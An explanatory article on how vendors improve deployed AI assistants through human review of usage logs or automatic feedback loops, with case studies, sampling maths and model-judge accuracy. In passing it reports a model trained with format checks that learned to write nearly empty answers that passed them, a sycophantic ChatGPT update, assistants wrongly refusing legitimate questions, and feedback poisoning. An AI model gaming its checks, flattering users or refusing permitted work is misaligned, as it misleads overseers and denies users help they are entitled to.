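# Improving deployed AI assistants: human review of usage logs versus automatic feedback loops

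## What does it mean for a deployed assistant to learn from its users, and why do some vendors prevent it?

An AI assistant is a program that answers requests made in ordinary language and often acts on them, for example by playing a song, editing a code file or opening a ticket with the IT department. Most current assistants run on a large language model, a program that has learned from a very large body of text to produce plausible writing. As people use an assistant, its vendor collects evidence of what goes wrong, mainly in logs. A log is the stored record of one conversation, including the assistant's calls to other software, the version of the assistant that answered and any rating the user gave.

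A vendor can use logs to improve an assistant in two ways. In log review, software first replaces names, numbers and other identifying details (masking). People then read a sample of the logs to find faults, which the vendor fixes in a tested release. In an automatic feedback loop, users' reactions change the assistant's later behaviour without a person approving each change. People call both of these "learning", and they also use the word when an assistant merely takes account of what someone typed five minutes ago. The meaning of "learning" in a given product depends on which part of the assistant changes.

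### What can change after release

The model's weights are the numbers that determine what it writes. Fine-tuning is further training that changes the weights of an existing model. A checkpoint is a saved version of the weights that the vendor can test, deploy or restore. Deploying a new checkpoint affects everyone who uses the model.

The system prompt is a set of standing instructions that the vendor places before every conversation. Vendors can edit it much faster than they can replace a model. According to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), after a bad ChatGPT update in April 2025, the company changed the system prompt late on a Sunday night to limit the harm. On Monday it began a rollback to an earlier version, which took about 24 hours.

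Many assistants also search a knowledge base, a collection of articles and documents, and add the passages they find to the model's input before it answers. Correcting an article changes the answers that draw on it without changing the model's weights.

Some systems store rules for rewriting requests. Alexa, Amazon's voice assistant, might mishear a request as "play maj and dragons". *Feedback-Based Self-Learning in Large-Scale Conversational AI Agents* (Ponnusamy, Ghias and colleagues, 2019) describes a database that replaces this with "play imagine dragons" before the language-understanding component interprets the words.

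Stored memory is text that the system keeps about a user or a task and later adds to the model's input. Oracle's *Long-Term Memory Support for Agents* describes a system that keeps notes for each user, searches them when that user returns, and adds the relevant ones to the conversation. Memory can also apply to more than one user. ThoughtSpot's *Learn from conversations* describes a feature, off by default, that lets a user with coaching rights correct an answer and saves the correction as a rule for future questions on the same data.

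The text of the current conversation, by contrast, changes the answers only for a while. Moveworks' *Continuous Learning*, a help page for a workplace assistant, explains that the model's input includes the user's messages, the assistant's own replies, the results of searches and other tool calls, and any comment the user typed after clicking a thumbs-up or thumbs-down. The model can follow instructions anywhere in that text, so a user who asks for shorter answers gets them and may conclude that the assistant has learned a preference. But models accept only a limited amount of input, long inputs slow the reply, and irrelevant material can lower its quality, so Moveworks filters the history. Once the request for shorter answers is filtered out, the assistant seems to have forgotten it.

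The evidence for any longer-lasting change is either explicit or implicit feedback. Explicit feedback is a judgment the user states on purpose, such as a thumbs-down or a written comment. Implicit feedback is a judgment inferred from the user's behaviour, such as rephrasing a request, stopping a song or keeping an edit. An older Moveworks data sheet lists both kinds, with a thumbs-up as a positive signal, a click on a suggested link as a weaker positive signal, and filing a ticket after receiving an answer as a negative signal. Authors use the terms differently. Ponnusamy and colleagues class a spoken "stop" as explicit because the user addresses the system directly. But the user may have said it because the phone rang, so someone still has to infer the judgment, which is a reason to class it as implicit.

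### Training on user data and changing without approval

Customers who ask whether an assistant "learns from us" may be asking one or both of two largely separate questions: whether the vendor trains on their data, and whether the assistant's behaviour changes without a person's approval.

OpenAI trains on user data, but it does not let each conversation change ChatGPT by itself, and people at the company decide whether to release each new version. OpenAI's *How your data is used to improve model performance* says that the company may train on individual users' conversations unless they opt out, and that it excludes business customers' data from training by default. If someone who has opted out clicks a thumbs-up or thumbs-down, OpenAI may still train on the entire conversation.

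Moveworks' *Security* describes models trained mainly on data sampled from production use, many of which learn from several customers' anonymised requests at once. The company nevertheless rules out automatic long-term changes in the assistant's behaviour. Betterworks, whose writing aid helps employees phrase written answers at work, neither trains on user data nor lets its assistant's behaviour change automatically. According to its *Conversation AI Assist*, employees' data never trains the model, but staff may use thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings to improve the prompts. Stored memory can change an assistant's behaviour without any training.

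Customers can easily lose track of what their ratings do. On the user forum of ServiceNow, a maker of workplace software, one reply to a question in *Now Assist* (benm3, 2025) said that the company's assistant learns by itself if users click the thumbs-up or thumbs-down buttons. In another thread, *AI Agent Training?* (2025), a user answered that they believed the ratings go into a table for analytics reports. Neither reply is an official statement.

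My AskAI, which makes customer-service assistants, complains in *What is Self-Learning AI?* (2026) that vendors market three different things as "self-learning": a rating button that adds items to a queue for administrators, a one-time import of old support tickets, and a continuous process that drafts new knowledge articles from human staff's replies. My AskAI uses the term for its own version of the continuous process, in which a manager approves, edits or rejects each draft and the model's weights stay fixed. Because a person approves every change, the product is more like log review than an automatic feedback loop.

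### Four designs, from approved to automatic

Moveworks relies on slow, approved updates. Its staff review masked samples of usage and then release improvements. The assistant adapts to a user by itself only within a limited number of conversation turns.

ChatGPT changes through periodic updates. OpenAI reported making five major updates to GPT-4o, a main ChatGPT model at the time, between its launch in May 2024 and the start of May 2025. It said each update involved new training, a round of tests and a human decision to launch.

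Cursor, which makes a code editor, retrains its model Composer on users' reactions. The company can release a new checkpoint as often as every five hours, according to Jackson, Trapani and colleagues in *Improving Composer through real-time RL*. Each checkpoint must first pass a set of tests, but Jackson and colleagues mention no human sign-off.

As Ponnusamy and colleagues described it in 2019, Alexa's rewriting system updated its database every day from users' rephrasings. No one labelled the data by hand, and a statistical filter removed rewrites that made results worse.

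Speed and automation do not increase exactly together along this scale. Alexa's daily cycle was slower than Cursor's, and it could change only the wording of requests, whereas Cursor adjusts all of a model's weights. Online learning means updating a system continually from the data it receives in use, rather than occasionally from a fixed dataset. Cursor comes close to this with its weights, and Alexa did something comparable with a lookup table.

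### Moveworks' case against live training

Few vendors explain a refusal to automate as fully as Moveworks does. Its help page gives seven reasons not to train models continually on users' conversations and feedback:

1. Privacy and confidentiality. Training can carry personal data or trade secrets into the weights, and they may then surface in another person's answers, even a colleague's. Moveworks imagines a user who rejects one summary of a company document and gives the next a thumbs-up. The user wants to teach the assistant how to summarise, but the model may also absorb the contents, which could be private to one team.
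2. Difficulty of removing what a model has learned. By Moveworks' account, the standard remedy is to delete the model and start again from a checkpoint that predates the sensitive example. Until retraining is complete, the vendor must either run that older, weaker checkpoint or leave the exposed model in service. Research on "machine unlearning", which tries to remove specific data from trained models, has not yet produced a definitive solution.
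3. Poisoning. Bad actors can manipulate a model more easily when no person checks the training data. Where they do it by giving dishonest feedback to change how a system treats other users, the term is feedback poisoning.
4. Quality control. Users' messages contain errors, bias and inappropriate material, and a model that trains on them unchecked may give worse answers.
5. Regulation. Many of Moveworks' customer agreements come with strict rules on handling and keeping data. Live training can conflict with legal duties such as the right to erasure under the GDPR, the European Union's data-protection law.
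6. Stability. Automatic updates can change behaviour in unexpected ways. Moveworks prefers to leave a production model alone until thorough evaluation shows that its successor is ready and the company can tell customers what will change.
7. Compute. Live training needs so much computing power that Moveworks calls it "cost prohibitive to any vendor".

All seven reasons concern training, which changes the model's weights. The policy is broader and excludes any automatic long-term change based on feedback or conversations alone. Moveworks is developing one exception, a store of each user's preferences that the system would add to the model's input in that user's later conversations. Moveworks compares this design to ChatGPT's memory feature.

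Other vendors make the argument more briefly, and some of their reasons are practical. My AskAI explains in *Does it get smarter the more conversations it has?* that its assistant does not learn from past conversations because changing answers are very hard to check for accuracy and the knowledge behind them becomes harder to manage. The company has since introduced a self-learning product, but a manager still approves what enters the knowledge base. Sensay's *Will the AI Assistant improve over time based on customer questions?* also rules out unsupervised changes, to prevent "drift or low-quality responses", and leaves it to customers' teams to add questions and answers from their logs.

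My AskAI also tried fine-tuning in production and abandoned it. The method tied the assistant to one tone, and the company found it untenable to fine-tune again whenever the knowledge base changed. The company also claims that nobody in customer-service AI retrains language models on customers' data, because this would break the industry's privacy and security commitments. My AskAI competes with the companies it is describing, and its claim covers only language models. Moveworks' training on production data may not contradict the claim, because Moveworks runs many models, some for jobs as narrow as detecting which language a user is writing in.

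These vendors are all describing their own products, and companies that sell to cautious corporate buyers have a commercial interest in presenting caution as good engineering. Moveworks offers no measurements for any of its seven reasons, and its page includes no trial in which live training leaked a document or degraded an assistant. The reasons could still be right, but they are arguments about what might happen, and each needs evidence from elsewhere.

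The policy still appears to be in force. Moveworks' page is undated, but at least some of its wording is old, because it gives GPT-4o as an example of a current model and Moveworks moved customers on its two faster upgrade tiers to GPT-5.2 in April 2026. Fortune (2025) also reported the company's sale to ServiceNow for $2.85 billion, and Moveworks' *Product updates* now mention an assistant named "ServiceNow Otto (built on Moveworks)". But in nearly thirty announcements from April 2026 and from July to October 2026, Moveworks introduced neither automatic learning from ratings nor the planned store of preferences. Several of the announcements give customers more control over changes. Since April, customers have been able to choose how early they receive a new reasoning model, and in the summer Moveworks added a version history, with a way to revert, for components that customers build themselves.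 The lack of an announcement is weak evidence that the policy is unchanged, but it is consistent with this move toward customer control. Planned releases can also cause unexpected behavior. After the April upgrade, Moveworks warned that some customers might see wordier explanations and leaked traces of the model's reasoning.

### Is the cost prohibitive?

The claim about compute is the easiest of the seven to check against what other companies do, and it is wrong as Moveworks words it. At least one vendor, Cursor, can afford to keep retraining its model on users' reactions and thinks it worth the money. Cursor described its method in March 2026, according to Daily Dose of Data Science. In each cycle, the company collects billions of tokens (words or pieces of words) from users' exchanges with the current checkpoint and converts the users' reactions into a reward signal, the number that reinforcement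 learning trains the model to increase. It then updates all the model's weights, tests the result and deploys it. The whole cycle takes about five hours.

Moveworks could answer that only training during a conversation counts as "live", and that Cursor trains in batches, so no weights change during a conversation. That reading makes Moveworks's claim defensible but much weaker. Customers who want an assistant to learn from corrections would probably be satisfied with one that improved several times a day, and the cost of training mid-conversation is no argument against training in batches.

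A narrower claim, that frequent retraining costs too much for many vendors, may well be true. Jackson and colleagues don't say what they spend, and Cursor's position is unusual. It reports trillions of tokens of use, and it trains on answers already generated for customers, which presumably spares it part of the expense of generating practice answers in a simulation. It also needs that volume, since Jackson and colleagues report that the training objective is noisy and that progress requires large batches. A vendor with a few thousand users might wait weeks to fill one batch, so a shortage of data could stop it before the price of computing did. Moveworks faces a further obstacle because it doesn't own the weights of the OpenAI models it uses for reasoning and planning. Training a separate model for each customer to keep their data apart would multiply the cost and leave each model with less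 to learn from.

The compute argument also doesn't count against automatic loops that leave the weights unchanged. Alexa's system processed the logs daily and updated a table of rewrites, without retraining the components that recognised speech and interpreted requests. Moveworks' planned store of preferences would add a little text to the model's input.

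## How does a team improve an assistant by reviewing its logs?

Vendors that rule out automatic changes still have to find out what their assistants get wrong. At Moveworks, annotators (people who read and label conversations) and machine-learning engineers do this work. Other teams have published more detail, and their methods follow much the same cycle. A team draws a sample of logs, masks sensitive data, reads the logs and writes free-form notes. It groups the notes into named faults, counts and ranks them, and finds the cause of the worst. Then it chooses a fix, tests and releases it, and measures the fault again.

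### From a sample to a ranked list

If a team reviews a random sample of conversations, it can use the share with a given fault to estimate how common that fault is across all conversations. Moveworks samples at random and prioritizes the most frequent issues.

Random sampling wastes some of the readers' time when many requests are nearly identical. Tsymboi, Stoianov and colleagues (2026), in *From Production Traffic to Post-Training*, had this problem at T-Tech, whose model serves over 200 internal applications. Many of the requests are templates with a few details changed. For their test set, they grouped requests by template and drew from each group in proportion to the square root of its size. A template with 10,000 requests supplied ten times as many examples as one with 100, rather than a hundred times. Such a sample covers more kinds of request, but the team can't use it to estimate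 how often a fault occurs without correcting for the uneven sampling.

After software has masked the sample, a reader describes what went wrong in ordinary words. Husain and Shankar (2025), in *Why is “error analysis” so important in AI evals*, want someone who knows the subject to do this, and suggest that beginners note only the first failure in each conversation, since an early mistake can cause later ones. The reader then groups similar notes into named faults and counts each group. The reader stops when new conversations no longer reveal new faults or change the definitions of old ones.

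Husain (2026), in *Automating Error Analysis*, calls it a common mistake to write the grading criteria before looking at any data. Reviewers who start from a ready-made list can easily miss problems it leaves out. *Understanding Communication Failures in Multi-Agent LLM Systems* (2026) describes a way to check for such gaps. Three annotators described what went wrong in each of 200 failed runs without seeing the researchers' list of faults. The researchers then measured how much of the annotators' descriptions the list covered.

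The team ranks the faults by frequency and severity and looks for the causes of those at the top, which may lie well before the visible error. If an assistant quotes last year's holiday allowance, the model may have invented the number, or it may have repeated an old article that the search returned. For *CUADebug* (2026), a study of AI agents that operate computers, six trained researchers started from the final symptom and worked backward to the earliest step that introduced a new mistake. Reviewers can do this only if the log includes tool calls and search results. When people at T-Tech examined logs of tool use, they found that the model seldom picked the wrong tool but more often failed to fill in the details in Russian.

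### Choosing a fix

The cause narrows the choice of fix, but a team also has to consider how it would undo the change.

| Fix | When it suits | What undoing it takes |
|---|---|---|
| Edit the system prompt | The model has the right information but misapplies it, or uses the wrong tone or format | Restoring the old text, which is quick, though a bad line can affect every conversation in the meantime |
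| Correct a knowledge article | Answers repeat something false or outdated, or the article lacks a needed fact | Restoring the old article and refreshing the search index |
| Repair a tool | A call fails, times out or returns wrong data | Redeploying the old code; refunds or cancellations already made remain |
| Change retrieval | The right article exists, but the search misses it or ranks it too low | Restoring the old settings, and sometimes rebuilding the whole index |
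| Fine-tune on curated examples | A fault persists across many topics after cheaper fixes, and reviewers can supply reliable examples of good answers | Returning to an earlier checkpoint and losing every other improvement made since |

A team can improve an assistant a lot without fine-tuning. GOV.UK Chat answers the British public's questions about government services, and the Government Digital Service's *GOV.UK Chat launches* (2026) announced its release in the GOV.UK app in May 2026. The team doesn't train the underlying model, according to *GOV.UK Chat*, an official record from DSIT, Britain's technology ministry. Staff instead use what they learn from the logs to change the source data, search, system prompt, question routing and safety filters, as the Government Digital Service's *Developing GOV.UK Chat* (2026) explains. They don't patch individual questions, because the assistant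 covers hundreds of thousands of pages and each improvement has to work across all of them.

During a web pilot of GOV.UK Chat, the Government Digital Service team noticed that some users got no answer because of how they had phrased their questions, so it let the assistant ask a clarifying question. The team's *5 things we learned testing GOV.UK Chat* (2026) reports that the assistant now answers 88% of questions within its scope, but gives no earlier figure for comparison. Accuracy rose from 76% at the earliest benchmark to 90%. The team credits both its own work and better underlying models, so the gain doesn't measure the effect of log review alone.

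T-Tech did fine-tune. Three annotators assigned a main failure to each of 2,500 responses. Errors in sorting text into categories were the largest single group, at 36.0%, but the company concentrated on failures to follow instructions, which came to 37.9% once it combined broken formats (21.0%) with other ignored instructions (16.9%). It considered how easy failures were to fix as well as how common they were. A program can check whether an answer obeys a length limit, whereas a wrong classification rarely gives training a clean signal.

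The training caused new problems. At first the model learned to write nearly empty answers that passed the format checks. Further training on tool use alone lowered one version's score on ordinary in-house requests from 66.0 to 62.7. Tsymboi and colleagues eventually trained three specialised versions and merged their weights. The merged model scored 0.85 on instruction following, compared with 0.83 for a model about seven times as large.

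### Testing before and after release

Regression tests, which check that a new version still does what the previous version did correctly, can catch side effects like these. Anthropic's *Demystifying evals for AI agents* recommends starting with 20 to 50 simple tasks taken from real failures. The collection should also include cases where the assistant should not do the behaviour being tested. A team that tests only whether its assistant searches when it should may end up with one that searches all the time. Each task needs several attempts because a model's output varies from run to run.

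GOV.UK Chat's team judges each change against six criteria, including factual accuracy, completeness and reliability. A change should improve at least one without making any other worse. The team's test sets pair users' questions with ideal answers or with the correct routing.

Even careful tests can miss a fault. In April 2026, Anthropic added an instruction limiting message length to the system prompt of Claude Code, its programming assistant. According to Anthropic's *An update on recent Claude Code quality reports*, several weeks of internal testing had shown no regressions. After users complained about quality, the company removed lines from the prompt one at a time and ran a broader set of tests, one of which showed a 3% drop. Anthropic withdrew the instruction four days after releasing it. The company now runs a broad set of tests on every change to that prompt and plans to release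 gradually any change that might make the model less capable.

A team therefore has to review the logs again after a release. It draws a new sample in the same way and counts the same fault by the same definition.

### How Adobe ranks errors

Maharaj, Qian and colleagues (2024), in *Evaluation and Continual Improvement for an Enterprise AI Assistant*, describe how Adobe reviews an assistant for its customer-data platform. An early version had an error rate above 50%, yet customers' surveys and feedback sessions suggested that they didn't think it was that bad. The team concluded that users tolerate some errors much better than others, and it defined three levels of severity:

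- **Severity 0:** the answer looks right but is wrong. A convincing invention about how a feature works belongs here, because it erodes users' trust.
- **Severity 1:** the answer looks wrong and the user can't get a better one, as when the assistant returns only a generic error message.
- **Severity 2:** the answer looks wrong but the user can recover, for example by rephrasing the question.

After training and practice exercises, non-experts label masked production logs in bulk, with several people working on each labelling task. Engineers who know how the assistant works then study a sample of the errors, look for patterns and decide what to change. The assistant is a chain of components, so the team also compares people's labels with the choices the system made in production. The comparison gives an error rate for each component and a supply of corrected examples for improving the models.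 A dashboard shows everyone involved how errors of each severity change over time.

In one development period, or "sprint", questions outside the assistant's scope were the largest source of severity 0 errors. Adobe added a classifier to reject such questions, and about nine in ten of its rejections were correct. The rest left legitimate questions unanswered. The engineers couldn't improve the classifier quickly, so they let users override its rejections. This turned a potential severity 1 error into a severity 2 error without any retraining.

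In the accompanying table, out-of-scope errors at severity 0 fall from 21.6% to 6.2%, while mistaken rejections appear at severity 2, at 6.9%. The table helps explain the method but can't establish the size of the gain, because Maharaj and colleagues label its data as illustrative and the figures for the second sprint add up to only 87.9%, without explanation.

*Adobe Summit Concierge Evaluation with Human in the Loop* (Chen, Fang and colleagues, 2025) gives counts for another Adobe assistant, which answered questions at the company's annual conference. Experts reviewed 624 interactions in two rounds a day, just before and during the event, and found 188 that needed action. Of these, 79 were errors in product knowledge, 31 were stock answers that needed improvement and 30 involved event data such as sessions and speakers. The share of questions wrongly rejected as out of scope fell from 4%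 to 3%. Prompt changes also cut the error rate from 4.35% to 1.45% in a component that rewrites follow-up questions. If those rates refer to the 276 queries that people checked, which the paper leaves unclear, errors fell from 12 to 4. The 624 interactions came from internal testers, so they may not reflect what visitors asked.

Adobe's severity scale suits an assistant that answers questions, but it fits less well when an assistant can act. A user may notice at once that the assistant has deleted the wrong file and still be unable to recover it. On Adobe's scale, that error would rank below a plausible but wrong answer about a menu. A team whose assistant issues refunds or edits files also needs to rank errors by the harm they cause.

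### An invented example: 300 support conversations

The numbers in this example are invented. An online electronics shop randomly samples 300 conversations from a week of its support assistant's logs and masks them. Two reviewers note the first fault in each conversation and group their notes. They find faults in 66 conversations, or 22%.

| Fault | Severity on Adobe's scale | Before | After |
|---|---|---|---|
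| States the wrong return period | 0 | 21 | 4 |
| Asks again for an order number the user has given | 2 | 18 | 19 |
| Fails to look up an order | 1 | 12 | 11 |
| Refuses a legitimate question until the user rephrases it | 2 | 9 | 8 |
| Cancels the wrong order | Needs a separate harm rating | 1 | 0 |
| Other | Mixed | 5 | 6 |
| **Total** | | **66** | **48** |

The team sends the wrong cancellation to an engineer the same day, although it occurred only once. She changes the cancellation tool to require the user to confirm the order number. Of the other faults, the wrong return period is the most frequent and the most severe. In 17 of the 21 cases, the search returned an old article that gave 30 days for all products, although the period for electronics is now 14. In the other four, the search returned the right article, but the model did not apply the exception. The team corrects the old article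 and adds a line to the system prompt about exceptions for particular products.

The regression tests consist of the 21 failed questions and 100 questions that the assistant had answered correctly. The new version gets 20 of the 21 right but fails six of the 100, because it now asks what the product is even when the user has named it. After the team rewords the prompt, the assistant still gets 20 of the 21 right and now gets all 100 of the others right, so the team releases the change.

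Two weeks later, the reviewers read another 300 conversations and found the wrong return period in 4, down from 21 in the first batch. Customers asked about returns in 60 conversations in the first batch and 57 in the second, so a change in what customers asked about doesn't explain the drop. The counts for faults that the team left alone barely moved, which suggests that the reviewers hadn't become more lenient. Wrong cancellations fell from one to zero, but the batches were too small for that to be evidence of improvement. To check that fix, the team had to test directly whether the tool refused to cancel an order without confirmation.

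### When reviewers disagree

The counts are useful only if different reviewers would reach roughly the same ones. To check, a team can use double annotation, in which two people label the same conversations independently. It can then calculate Cohen's kappa, which measures how far two reviewers agree beyond what chance would produce:

κ = (pₒ − pₑ) / (1 − pₑ)

Here pₒ is the share of cases where they agree, and pₑ is the share where they would agree by chance, given how often each of them uses each label. A kappa of 1 means perfect agreement, and 0 means no more agreement than chance would produce.

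Suppose the shop's two reviewers both read the same 100 conversations. Both find a fault in 16 and no fault in 70. Reviewer A alone finds a fault in 8, and reviewer B alone in 6. They agree on 86%. A marks 24% as faulty and B marks 22%, so they would agree by chance on 0.24 × 0.22 + 0.76 × 0.78, or about 64.6%. Kappa is (0.86 − 0.646) / (1 − 0.646), or about 0.60.

T-Tech's annotators had an agreement score of 0.62 when choosing among six kinds of failure, and the company used the majority's choice. In *An Empirical Study on Failures in Automated Issue Solving* (2025), the two original annotators first tried to resolve their disagreements themselves. Disagreements often show that a definition is vague, and the team can clarify it in written guidelines. GOV.UK Chat's assessors, for instance, call an answer accurate only if it meets all the standards of published government content, and many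 of the answers they mark as inaccurate are only incomplete. A more lenient rule would produce a higher accuracy figure from the same logs.

Guidelines work better when they break a broad judgment into narrower ones. Adobe later replaced its single decision about severity with a series of less subjective questions and reported more consistent labels, though it gave no figures. At T-Tech, annotators comparing two answers filled in a checklist and also gave an overall verdict. Tsymboi and colleagues could reproduce the annotators' consensus from the checklists alone, with a kappa of 0.87 for content-writing tasks. Kappa fell to 0.49 when they kept only the objective items, so a checklist evidently still needs some items that ask annotators to judge quality.

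Husain and Shankar prefer to avoid disagreement between reviewers by giving one expert, whom they call a "benevolent dictator", the final say. This is a sensible way to find faults quickly, but it is riskier for comparing counts before and after a release, because nobody would notice if the expert's standards had shifted. A high kappa, which indicates strong agreement between reviewers, doesn't prove that they are right either, since two people can share the same misunderstanding.

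### Slow reading, missing context and rare faults

Human review is slow. *Invisible failures in human-AI interactions* (2026), a study of failures that users don't point out, notes that a thorough review of one conversation can require extensive research and is often feasible only with help from AI. Software can reduce the work while leaving the judgment to people. Husain describes a tool that updates the list of faults as a person annotates, checks earlier logs for each new pattern and selects what the person reads next. Small reviews can be fast, like the twice-daily rounds at Adobe's conference. Finding the cause of a fault can still take time. Anthropic needed more than a week to identify a bug that made Claude Code forget its earlier reasoning.

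Hiring more reviewers doesn't help if they read badly. In *Real-World Summarization* (2025), annotators marked errors in short summaries, and only 24% of the annotators passed the attention checks. Experts examined 20 marks for each type of error and found no actual error in slightly over half. A team that trusted those marks would have spent much of its time on faults that didn't exist. This is a good reason to train annotators, as Adobe does, and to have an expert check their work before anyone plans a fix.

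Reviewers also lack the user's context. Someone who leaves after one answer may be satisfied or may have given up, and the log often looks the same in both cases. Expert reviewers can supply some of this context. Woodin explains in *How the AI Assistant works* that clinicians at Upheal, which makes software for therapists, review the assistant's behaviour in sensitive situations such as discussions of risk. Other teams get context from users. Moveworks draws on support tickets and comments in workplace chat, and the Government Digital Service had 15 people keep diaries of their use for a week. These methods don't reveal the purpose of an ordinary conversation if the user said nothing more about it.

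Finally, counting faults favours frequent ones over rare serious ones. A fault that affects one conversation in 10,000 has only about a 3% chance of appearing in a random batch of 300, and a team that fixes frequent issues first would rank it low even if it did appear. Severity ratings help only after someone has found the fault, so teams also have to search deliberately for dangerous cases. Moveworks tests its whole system with simulated users who have particular goals and simulated responses from outside tools. GOV.UK Chat's team had the UK's AI Security Institute try to break the assistant's safeguards. These tests cover only situations somebody thought to try, so a serious complaint from a real user should go straight to an engineer, however rare the fault seems.

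## How many conversations must be reviewed, and what do user ratings add?

How many conversations a team should read depends on how rare a fault it wants to be able to find. Let p be the share of all conversations that contain the fault. One randomly chosen conversation is free of it with probability 1 − p, and n of them are all free of it with probability (1 − p)ⁿ. For a 95% chance of seeing the fault at least once, that second probability has to fall to 5%, which gives:

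n = ln(0.05) / ln(1 − p)

| Conversations with the fault | Conversations to read | Reading time at three minutes each |
|---|---|---|
| 1 in 100 | 299 | 15 hours |
| 1 in 1,000 | 2,995 | 150 hours |
| 1 in 10,000 | 29,956 | 1,498 hours |

Because ln(0.05) is close to −3, and ln(1 − p) is close to −p when p is small, n is roughly 3/p. If a fault is ten times rarer, reviewers need to read about ten times as many conversations to have the same chance of seeing it.

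The same approximation applies when a team finds no faults. By the "rule of three", if n random conversations contain no example of a fault, the 95% upper bound on its frequency is about 3/n. If the fault were more common than that, the chance of finding no examples would be less than 5%. The electronics shop in the invented example found no wrong cancellations in its second batch of 300, so the true rate could still be as high as 1%. The single case in the first batch had suggested a rate of about 0.3%, so the second batch couldn't rule out that the problem had become worse.

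The numbers in the table are minimums because they apply only if reviewers recognise the fault every time they see it. If they notice it only 80% of the time, they must read 373 conversations rather than 299 to find a fault that occurs in 1 of 100. One example may also be too few to find a cause, and reviewers must read about 630 conversations for a 95% chance of seeing three.

Measuring how common a fault is takes more reading than finding it. The shop saw the wrong return period in 21 of its first 300 conversations, or 7%, but the 95% confidence interval is about 5% to 10%. Halving that interval would take about 1,200 conversations.

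### Random, stratified and targeted samples

In a random sample, every conversation has the same chance of selection, so the share of faulty conversations in the sample is a fair estimate of the overall share. But the sample contains few examples of anything unusual. If 5% of the shop's conversations involve a cancellation or refund, where the assistant can do the most harm, a random batch of 300 will contain only about 15 of them.

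For a stratified sample, the team divides the logs into groups and decides how many conversations to read from each. The shop could read 150 conversations with a cancellation or refund and 150 without. Suppose reviewers find faults in 30 of the first group (20%) and 15 of the second (10%). The fault rate in the whole sample is 45 out of 300, or 15%, which is too high because half the sample involves a cancellation or refund, compared with 5% of all conversations. Weighting each group by its share of the traffic gives 0.05 × 20% + 0.95 × 10%, or 10.5%. A stratified sample can therefore estimate how common a fault is, provided the team knows the size of each group and samples randomly within it.

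A targeted sample consists of conversations that look suspicious, for instance because a tool call failed or the user clicked a thumbs-down. Reviewing one is often the way to find faults with the least effort, but it can't be used to estimate how common they are. If half of the conversations with a thumbs-down contain a certain fault, the fault could affect 1% of all conversations or 20%, because the team has learned nothing about the conversations it didn't select. If the team also read a random sample of those, the design would be stratified.

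### What a model judge adds

A model judge is a language model that grades or sorts another model's conversations. It can process every log, which people can't, and select a targeted sample for them to read.

If 1,000 of 1,000,000 conversations contain a particular fault, a judge that catches 80% of the faults and wrongly flags 2% of the other conversations will flag 800 real cases and 19,980 false ones. Only 3.8% of the 20,780 flagged conversations contain the fault, but that is 38 times the rate in the logs as a whole. To have a 95% chance of seeing at least one real case, a person would need to read 77 randomly chosen flagged conversations, compared with 2,995 randomly chosen conversations without the judge.

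The number of flags is a bad measure of the number of faults. In this example the judge flags 2.1% of conversations when only 0.1% are faulty. A team that knows the judge's error rates can correct for them:

true rate = (share flagged − false-alarm rate) / (catch rate − false-alarm rate)

With the numbers above, that is (2.078% − 2%) / (80% − 2%), or 0.1%. But when faults are rare, a small error in the judge's assumed false-alarm rate can greatly change the result. If the real rate were 1.9% and the team believed it was 2%, the true fault rate would be 0.23%, more than double the team's estimate. To estimate a false-alarm rate of 2% to within 0.1 percentage points, people would have to check the judge's verdicts on about 75,000 fault-free conversations.

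The judge also misses 200 faults, which reviewers can't find by reading only flagged conversations. About 1 in 4,900 of the 979,220 unflagged conversations contains one of these faults, so a person would have to read about 14,700 unflagged conversations for a 95% chance of seeing one. The missed faults may also have something in common. For example, a judge that wrongly treats 30 days as the shop's return period will pass every answer that gives that figure.

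### How well judges agree with people

Few studies compare model judges with people on real conversations, and the results are mixed. In *User Feedback Provides a Unique Signal that LLMs Can not Detect*, Don-Yehiya, Choshen and Abend (2026) had models rewrite answers that users had complained about. Gemini 3.1 Pro then judged whether each rewrite dealt with the complaint. Its agreement with human annotators was weak on 63 cases from real conversations (kappa = 0.24) but much stronger on 94 cases in which the researchers had planted the error (kappa = 0.81). Sixty-three cases are too few for a precise figure, but the gap is wide enough to make results from artificial tests a poor guide to performance on logs.

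The planted errors also show where a judge can go wrong. When the judge compared an original answer with a copy that had one small error added, it chose the original at least 96% of the time. But when it compared two rewrites by a fairly strong model, only one of which had removed the error, it chose the corrected one in 54.6% of cases. Don-Yehiya and colleagues attribute this partly to a bias toward changes in style. They also found that a model judged less accurately on errors it couldn't fix without help (72.2%) than on errors it could (87.7%). If that holds in production, a judge similar to the assistant will tend to miss the assistant's own errors.

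Judges can also struggle with the simpler task of noticing that a user has complained. In *User Feedback in Human-LLM Dialogues*, Liu, Zhang and Choi (2025) hand-labelled users' later messages in 109 real conversations and compared GPT-4o-mini's labels with their own. The model found only 35.9% of the messages that contained feedback, and 61.1% of its picks were correct. GPT-4o-mini is a small, older model, so a current one may well do better.

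Agreement can be much higher when the judge has a narrow question and something to check the answer against. *Talk, Evaluate, Diagnose* (2026) reports a kappa of 0.84 to 0.92 for judges that checked one subgoal at a time against grading notes. The study used simulated users and counted ambiguous cases as agreement, which inflates the result. Agreement is lower for broad judgments. In *Unjamming Deferrals* (2026), which tested an assistant for students' questions about policy, GPT-5.4 and human raters reached a kappa of 0.40 on whether answers followed from the retrieved documents, but only 0.14 on whether they were correct. GPT-5.4 also scored correctness higher, averaging 1.44 out of 2 against the raters' 1.24.

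The choice of judge matters too, though not always predictably. *Judge's Verdict* (2025) compared 54 models with human annotators, whose average kappa with one another was 0.80. Half of the models reached a human level of agreement, and some fairly small open models scored higher than GPT-4.1. Combining judges doesn't always help. *Using LLM-as-a-Judge/Jury to Advance Scalable, Clinically-Validated Safety Evaluations of Model Responses* (2026) tested three judges on replies to users showing signs of psychosis. Their kappas with the human consensus were 0.56, 0.68 and 0.75, and their majority vote scored 0.74, no better than the best judge alone. Agreement also ranged from 0.34 to 0.97 depending on the criterion, so a single overall figure would have hidden a criterion on which the judges were unreliable.

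A team therefore has to test its judge on its own logs, separately for each fault, against human labels. Agreement between two models can't replace this test. In *Invisible failures in human-AI interactions*, Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.4 judged whether conversations had failed. Their agreement (kappa) was 0.62 when they read the conversations and 0.84 when they read only a summary of labels that they and a third model had already assigned. The summary gave them less to disagree about, and any mistake in it would have misled both.

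### Who rates, and why silence is ambiguous

Ratings come from users, who know what they wanted, and cost the vendor almost nothing, but most users don't give them. Among Adobe's early customers, Maharaj and colleagues found that 76% of interactions received no explicit feedback, 11% received positive feedback and 13% negative. In the most responsive of ten organisations, 61% of interactions went unrated, and two organisations gave no feedback at all. About 30% of the feedback came from one user, so that person's standards had a large effect on the overall score.

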